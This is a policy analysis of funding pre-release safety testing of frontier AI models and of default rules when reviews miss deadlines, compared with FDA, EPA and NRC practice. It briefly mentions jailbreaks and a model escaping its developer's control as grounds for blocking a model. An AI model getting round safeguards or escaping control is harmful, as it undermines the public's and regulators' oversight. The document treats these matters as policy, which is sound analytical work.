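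The U.S. House bill already contains a very small levy. Large developers would have to register every year and pay a fee to cover the cost of running the register, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for late payment. The fee would not cover testing, but Congress could extend it. If testing became compulsory, the best of these options would probably be a levy with a guaranteed minimum of taxpayer funding. The levy would provide most of the money, and the minimum would keep some testers at work if levy payments were late.

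### Auditors hired by the developer

The government could also let the developer and the auditor arrange payment between themselves. Under the same bill, every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. Neither company could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make the payment depend on the result.

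Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. In the June draft, the director of CAISI would have issued the licences, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. The July bill gives that job to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the rules on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, which may be difficult for an organisation whose main customers would be AI companies.

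A developer could favour a lenient organisation, and an organisation could be lenient to win another contract. The bill has some useful protections against this. The organisation must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, and a senior member must certify that it leaves out nothing material. The organisation can lose its licence if models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless it reported the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice. The government can also order an extra assessment to check the organisation's findings.

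Other parts of the bill weaken the pressure to be careful. Licensed organisations would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from the models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without that immunity, few organisations might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But with it, most of the pressure that lawsuits might have created has to come from the threat of losing a licence.

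The market may also be very small at first. Under the bill, developers would not have to hire an organisation until at least a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report annually on how many organisations existed, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. Having a dozen organisations rather than two would make late assessments less likely, but it would also make it easier for developers to shop around. The Commerce Department could avoid much of this difficulty by assigning an organisation to each developer and charging the developer for the assessment.

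The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on auditors hired by the companies, but with fewer protections. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement with four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor and an independent board committee. None of these layers requires the auditor to be licensed or regulates how the company pays it. In October, California adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which may eventually fill part of the gap.

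On 3 December, the White House met representatives of the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to the year-end deadline for hiring auditors, but they have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, according to CNA (2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before they know what to check against. That is manageable if they spend January learning how the companies work, but any early verdict would be hard to interpret.

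These audits would also do a different job from the testing at CAISI and UK AISI. An auditor doesn't have to test every new model before release to check whether a company's monitoring works, so paying for auditors doesn't remove the need to pay for testers.

### When only a few companies pay

The FDA collects fees on thousands of products, so it can risk displeasing any one payer. One drug application fee is about 0.3 percent of its yearly fee income. If five AI developers split the testing body's $45 million budget equally, each would pay 20 percent, and losing one would cost the body $9 million, enough to cover salaries and overhead for about 25 people. If the levy were proportional to spending and one developer accounted for 40 percent of the total, that developer would pay $18 million.

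This could affect even honest testers. A manager deciding whether to publish a harsh report might remember that the developer pays for a fifth of the staff. A few companies can also coordinate their demands more easily than hundreds can. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did so when they asked the White House to leave their A/B tests alone. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring notes may raise antitrust concerns.

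A compulsory levy would remove the threat of withdrawal. Congress could set the amount by formula and have another part of the government collect it, so that the testers never had to discuss money with the companies they tested. A reserve would help if a developer paid late or went out of business. The FDA's reserve is capped at 14 weeks of spending. For a body that spends $45 million a year, that would be about $12 million, enough to replace a year's payments from one of five equal payers.

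## What happens when the review is unfinished at the deadline

Even a well-funded testing body will sometimes fail to finish a review by the deadline, for example because a long test crashed or two testers disagree about a worrying result. The default rule then determines whether the developer can release the model anyway.

### Four default rules in existing law

Before a company can give an experimental drug to volunteers in the United States, it must send the FDA its plans for the trial. Section 505(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act uses default approval, so the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the plans unless the agency objects. To stop the trial, the FDA imposes a clinical hold, for example because volunteers would face an unreasonable risk or because the company has sent too little information to judge the risk. The default then reverses, and the company must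 wait until the FDA lifts the hold.

A reviewer can therefore lawfully stop the trial if the file has too little information to finish the review, but if the review is unfinished because two colleagues have left, the trial goes ahead. Congress may accept that risk because a first trial usually exposes a few dozen people under medical supervision, and the doctors can stop it.

A drug on sale might reach millions of people, and a company can't start selling one until the FDA approves it, even if the FDA misses its deadline. Section 505(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bans the sale of a new drug unless an approval "is effective".

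The FDA can also decline to approve an application in its current form by sending a complete response letter. Its regulations require the letter to describe the specific deficiencies and, where possible, to recommend what the company could do about them. The company can then fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw the application or ask for a hearing. The letter isn't meant for reviews that are merely late, because lateness is not a deficiency in the application. But if the data are plainly inadequate, the FDA may send the letter before inspecting the factory or reviewing the label, to save work on a drug it couldn't approve anyway.

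Executive Order 14300 penalises the NRC for long reviews by capping the hourly fees it can recover, but a company still can't build a reactor without permission when a deadline passes. Suppose the cap for a new reactor is 20,000 hours. If the review takes 23,000 hours, the NRC can't bill the applicant for the last 3,000, worth about $960,000 at its usual rate. The law still requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, so other licence holders might pay the difference through their annual fees. The staff could also avoid the penalty by refusing a difficult design early, which the order was presumably not meant to encourage.

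### When the FDA misses a goal date

In June 2025, the FDA told KalVista Pharmaceuticals that it would miss the 17 June goal date for sebetralstat, a pill for attacks of hereditary angioedema, because of the agency's heavy workload and limited resources. The FDA approved the pill in early July. KalVista couldn't sell it in the meantime, and the delay didn't entitle the company to a refund of its application fee.

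Almost nothing happens automatically when a drug's goal date passes. The company can ask when to expect a decision or complain to senior officials. It can also sue over unreasonable delay, but few companies want to sue the people who are about to judge their drug. Courts are also reluctant to move one applicant ahead of the others, and a company that wins gets only a decision, which may be a refusal.

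The pressure on the FDA to meet its deadlines comes mostly from its overall on-time rates, which one late review would hardly change but 50 would. The agency reports these rates to Congress, has to explain missed goals and say how it will correct them, and needs the industry's support when the fee agreement comes up for renewal.

The FDA makes a more useful commitment to device companies. If it hasn't decided on a 510(k) submission within 100 FDA days, ten more than the goal, it promises to send the company written feedback on the outstanding issues and to discuss them. A similar duty would add little work for AI testers. The day after a missed deadline, they could tell the developer which tests they had finished, which remained and who was holding up the work.

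### How default approval ended for drugs

The United States once approved new drugs for sale by default too. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the FDA acted. The agency could postpone that date to no later than 180 days after filing, when it had to refuse the application or let it take effect.

In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence weak and told the company before the 60 days ran out that its application was incomplete. Each time the company sent more material, she found it inadequate, and the 60 days began again. This continued until March 1962, when the company withdrew the application because doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but relatively few in the United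 States, where most cases came from tablets the company had sent to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed research.

Default approval came fairly close to putting thalidomide on the American market. A busier reviewer might have missed the 60-day deadline. The drug stayed off the market because its reviewer was stubborn, had time to read the file, and had a lawful way to restart the clock.

The 1962 amendments ended automatic approval. They also required companies to show that their drugs worked, so the new default's own effect is hard to isolate. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new active ingredients reaching the market each year fell by more than half. Part of that fall had started before 1962, and part probably came from the cost of longer trials. Reviews also grew much longer, averaging 33 months by 1991. Because the agency could now reject a drug after the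 deadline, Congress could leave it short of reviewers without putting untested drugs on sale, but applicants and patients had to wait longer.

The switch also created a backlog of older drugs. The effectiveness requirement applied to drugs the FDA had let through since 1938, so the agency had to go back over more than 3,400 products. By 1984 it had found that more than 1,000 of them lacked adequate evidence, and it still had cases pending. A law requiring approval for AI models would need a rule for those already in use, or testers might spend their first year on models about to become obsolete.

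### How it ended for chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review by up to 90 days. If the agency took no action by the deadline, the company could start production. To stop or restrict the chemical, the EPA had to make a case against it, often with very little data, because the law didn't require companies to run a standard set of safety tests first.

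Since June 2016, the EPA has had to reach a decision on every new chemical before production starts. It can find that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, or it can restrict the chemical or demand more information. The agency says it had made formal risk findings on only about a fifth of new chemicals under the old law, so its workload rose sharply, but it received little extra money.

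A backlog formed almost at once, and by January 2017 the EPA had more than 600 cases under review, roughly twice the usual number. It cleared the backlog within months, but the delays returned. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency had been finishing fewer than a tenth of these reviews within 90 days.

The 2016 law also sets a small penalty for missing the deadline. The EPA must refund the company's fee, unless the company caused the delay, and it still has to make the decision. In the first years of the new fee system, the fee was $16,000 for most companies, which is too little to change how a federal agency hires. Companies also often agreed to pause the review clock, since refusing might have meant a quick restriction.

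For both drugs and chemicals, regulators examined more products after the switch and companies waited longer, as expected. It is harder to say whether fewer people were harmed. The case that fewer were is reasonably good for drugs, because the new law also kept out products that didn't work. For chemicals, illnesses may take decades to appear, and nobody has a good count of the harm that the extra reviews prevented.

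### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The US government held back two AI models in June 2026 without a deadline or a published standard. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and switched it off because of an export-control directive issued three days later. Before issuing the directive, the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily, and the company had resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

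The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies have Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. It lifted the controls after CAISI tested a fix for Fable, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* gives the same date). Anthropic then promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release. It also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, techniques that get around a model's safeguards, so that companies and officials could agree which ones were serious.

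On 26 June, OpenAI began the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that the White House had requested. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI shared customers' names and officials gave feedback. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days later. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and network defenders. OpenAI also reported that the model had not crossed the company's own threshold for critical cyber risk.

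A review clock before release might not have prevented Fable's suspension. Outside researchers found the weakness once the model was in use, and a few dozen testers could easily have missed it in 30 days. A clock on the suspension might have helped more. When the FDA imposes a clinical hold, it must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has responded to all the issues, the agency must answer within another 30 days. Fable was back sooner than either limit required, so the same rule wouldn't have sped up the government. The main benefit would have been that Anthropic knew from the start what it had to fix and when it would get an answer.

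The same is true of GPT-5.6. A 30-day limit counted from 26 June would have ended on 26 July, 17 days after the actual release. Since agencies tend to use the time they have, a deadline might have made the preview longer. But on 26 June OpenAI could tell customers only that it hoped for general release in "the coming weeks". A published end date would have let customers plan, and a published standard would have given OpenAI a basis for objecting if officials had asked for another month. The critics whom Roytburg and Nolan cite worried more about the lack of criteria and appeals than about the 13-day length of the preview.

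### OpenAI's rule for an unfinished test

While the executive order was creating a voluntary scheme, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposed a compulsory one. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the center had enough expertise and staff. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

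CAISI couldn't block a model even if it finished its review on time. It would recommend safeguards, and the developer would decide whether to release, then publish the findings and its response. The default rule therefore matters less than it would for drugs. A missed deadline would deprive the public of the findings, but there would be no veto to lose. A commentator quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* pointed out that the framework is also unclear about what should follow if CAISI thinks a model is too dangerous to release.

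In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology (named after OpenAI's paper), Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. She argues that disclosure and later lawsuits may be enough for ordinary harms but cannot undo a catastrophe. She suggests either funding CAISI well enough to meet the deadlines or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

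Her point about capacity is strong. She estimates that the June House draft implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, and thinks the main constraints would be expert salaries and classified computing. That is more than twice the illustrative $45 million budget for 30 reviews. But CAISI would also have to write standards, certify assessors and find ways to measure how much AI speeds up its own development, and several of those jobs need the same few experts.

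In OpenAI's favour, it does seem unfair to hold back a finished model because the government hired too few people, and a little odd to make a company wait for advice it could ignore. But the framework gives a developer that expects bad findings a reason to hope that CAISI won't finish. If the cyber tests are incomplete on the last day, there may be no cyber findings to publish, and the proposal doesn't mention partial results. The phrase "other constraints" could even cover delays that the developer caused.

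Most of that incentive would disappear if the review clock stopped while testers waited for something the developer must provide, and if CAISI published whatever it had found by the deadline, along with a list of the tests it hadn't finished.

CAISI should probably publish the findings itself, too. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of the FDA's complete response letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases left out most of the FDA's objections. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. AI developers might be more candid than the drug companies were, but a law shouldn't rely on them to disclose the findings fully.

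The framework's one penalty for skipping the evaluation is in a different chapter, where OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation. A developer could release its model to the public the day after the deadline, but it couldn't sell the model to the government until the evaluation was finished. That could give a company with large federal contracts a good reason to answer testers' questions quickly, but it would have little effect on a company that sells mainly to consumers.

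### Taking part, passing and going to court

U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) looks much stricter. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and ban developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

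The bill's text only requires developers to participate and to supply what the department asks for, although some news reports describe it as requiring them to meet federal criteria before release. The text sets no pass mark and no deadline for the tests. A developer that had supplied everything the department asked for could argue on day 10 that it was complying and could release the model, even if the tests had barely begun. The department could reply that leaving halfway through isn't participation. The bill doesn't define the word, so a court might have to decide.

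The minimum fine may also be too small to deter the largest companies. A developer that broke the rule for 30 days would pay at least $30 million, which is less than 2 percent of a month's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The actual fine could be much higher. The bill would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

A later proposal deals with stopping a model rather than testing it. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a court to halt a dangerous model. Anthropic confirmed in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* that it had written the draft and was circulating it among lawmakers. The Senate was working on a separate version at the time. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal as an early, private draft.

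Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could block a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

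An unfinished review could hardly meet that standard. If testers know on the last day that a model is good at hacking but haven't tested its safeguards, they can't yet show that an attack is imminent, so the model can stay on the market. The draft would also have made the Fable suspension much harder, because the government would have needed to persuade a judge that a newly discovered jailbreak threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion. People who think the suspension was arbitrary may see this as the draft's main attraction, a view in which Anthropic has an obvious interest.

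Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would let the government block some unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court afterwards, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They had published no text by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act similarly lets the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

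Whether Commerce can act before the judge rules determines who bears the risk in the meantime. If the case takes ten days, the public is exposed to the model for that time if Commerce must win first, while the developer loses ten days of sales if Commerce can act first. An emergency order that lapsed after, say, ten days unless a judge extended it would limit both the public's exposure and the developer's lost sales.

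| Proposal | If nobody has finished testing | Who could stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate, S. 2938, September 2025 | Developer can arguably release it if it has cooperated | Nobody on the basis of test results; fines for not taking part |
| OpenAI's framework, June 2026 | Developer can release it after the deadline | Nobody at CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developer can release it | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
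| Senate negotiators' plan, September 2026 | Not public | The government, with a challenge in court afterwards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Developer must wait | A new federal department |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Developer can apparently release it | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

The bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, is the only one in the table that clearly requires developers to wait for approval. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Understaffing would therefore block releases, rather than letting models go out untested as it would under OpenAI's framework. A Congress that disliked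 AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the last few hires.

### Who gains from an unfinished review

If a model is approved by default when the deadline passes, a developer with a risky model gains by using up the testers' time. It can answer a question on day 9 that it could have answered on day 2, send 4,000 pages of logs without an index, or submit as little documentation as the acceptance review allows. Developers with safe models have less to gain from these tactics, so the models approved without full testing would tend to be riskier than average. Politicians who want less testing can also get it by cutting the testers' budget, without having to vote against safety.

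If developers can't release a model until it is approved, they have a strong incentive to submit a complete file and answer questions quickly. The temptation to delay shifts to the reviewer. An official who holds a model for another month loses no sales and may avoid blame if something goes wrong. Rivals with a model already on the market also gain from delay, and could encourage it by raising questions about the safety of the model under review.

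Both kinds of delay are harder to hide when testers who answer "not yet" must write a letter explaining what is wrong. But if the letter counts as meeting the deadline, testers who are running late could send one with weak objections to get more time. Publishing the letters, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, would discourage this, as would allowing a quick appeal to a senior official who didn't work on the review.

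A penalty for missing the deadline would give CAISI a reason to hurry, but it could easily do more harm than good. CAISI is already short of staff, and taking money from it would delay the next review further. If it avoided the penalty by running fewer tests, more reviews would finish on time but the public would learn less. Fee caps make some sense for a regulator that can bill by the hour and might otherwise keep asking questions. CAISI charges no fees and can't hold a model back, so it has little power to abuse.

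### What waiting costs and what it can prevent

A simple calculation can help to choose between these defaults. Holding a model for t more days is worthwhile if

p × q × H > D × t

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious danger, given what testers know at the deadline. H is the harm it would cause after release, q is the chance that the danger would be found and fixed in the extra days, and D is the loss to society from each day of delay.

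Suppose testers want 15 more days, each day of delay costs $20 million, and they have an even chance of finding and fixing any danger in that time. The delay would cost $300 million. If the harm would be $1 billion, the threshold in several of the bills, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 60 percent. That figure falls to 6 percent for harm of $10 billion and 0.6 percent for $100 billion. Waiting for approval is therefore hard to justify for moderate harms but fairly easy for catastrophic ones, even when a catastrophe is unlikely.

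If the testers are all busy with another model, q, the chance that the extra 15 days will find the problem, might be only 5 percent. The break-even probability for a $10 billion harm then rises from 6 percent to 60 percent. Delay without testing protects people only for as long as it lasts. This is a fair argument for OpenAI's default when nobody at CAISI is looking at the model.

That argument applies to one model on one day, but a default rule also changes how people behave before the deadline. If developers of risky models learn to stall until time runs out, a larger share of the models that reach the deadline untested will be risky. It would be better to leave the choice open until the deadline and then ask the testers what they would do with more time.

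These inputs are all hard to measure. A developer's lost sales overstate D, because customers can often use a rival's model for two weeks, but delays to medical or security work may make D higher. H depends heavily on how quickly someone can stop the damage. Anthropic switched off Fable soon after the directive arrived, which would have limited the harm if attackers had been using it. H is likely to be higher for an open model, because nobody can recall it.

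### Extensions, partial releases and conditions

Khan's time-limited extension would fit this reasoning well, but it needs a second default for when the extension ends. The 1938 drug law allowed extensions but still made approval automatic at 180 days. An AI law could make the second default depend on what the testers had found.

Suppose a model's 45 days are up and testers have seen it break into a practice power network in 4 of 20 attempts. The developer has added a new, untested safeguard. The testers publish a short notice describing the unfinished work and take 15 more days. If the safeguard holds, the developer can release the model on day 60. If it fails, the Commerce Secretary has three days to issue an emergency order or let the release go ahead. If the testers had instead found nothing worrying and run out of time, the developer could release the model without waiting the extra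 15 days. These rules would keep some pressure on Congress to fund the testers while protecting the public when testers have already found a specific danger.

A staged release reduces both the risk of releasing a model before its review is finished and the harm of delaying it, because fewer people can misuse the model and some users get its benefits early. The GPT-5.6 preview worked roughly like this. During those two weeks, OpenAI continued testing and used feedback from partners to find where its safeguards blocked legitimate work. But selected banks and software companies are unlikely to attack a model the way the public will, so a preview without incidents is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold. A staged release should have an end date, after which the developer can open access unless the testers have raised a specific objection.

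The developer might also release the model with restrictions, such as withholding its code-running tool until testers have checked that tool. The EPA often agrees with a company to limit a new chemical's use until the company supplies more data. The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition based on early evidence, but it usually requires the company to complete a further trial.

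Such conditions work only if the regulator can enforce them. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, but the agency did not withdraw the approval until April 2023. Developers release more than six generations of frontier models in four years, so one that ignored its conditions might have retired the model before anyone could act. For a closed model, the law could set a date when access to the restricted tool ends if the tests are missing or have gone badly. The developer could cut off access within hours. Such conditions are nearly useless for open models, because users can add the restricted tool themselves on the day of release.
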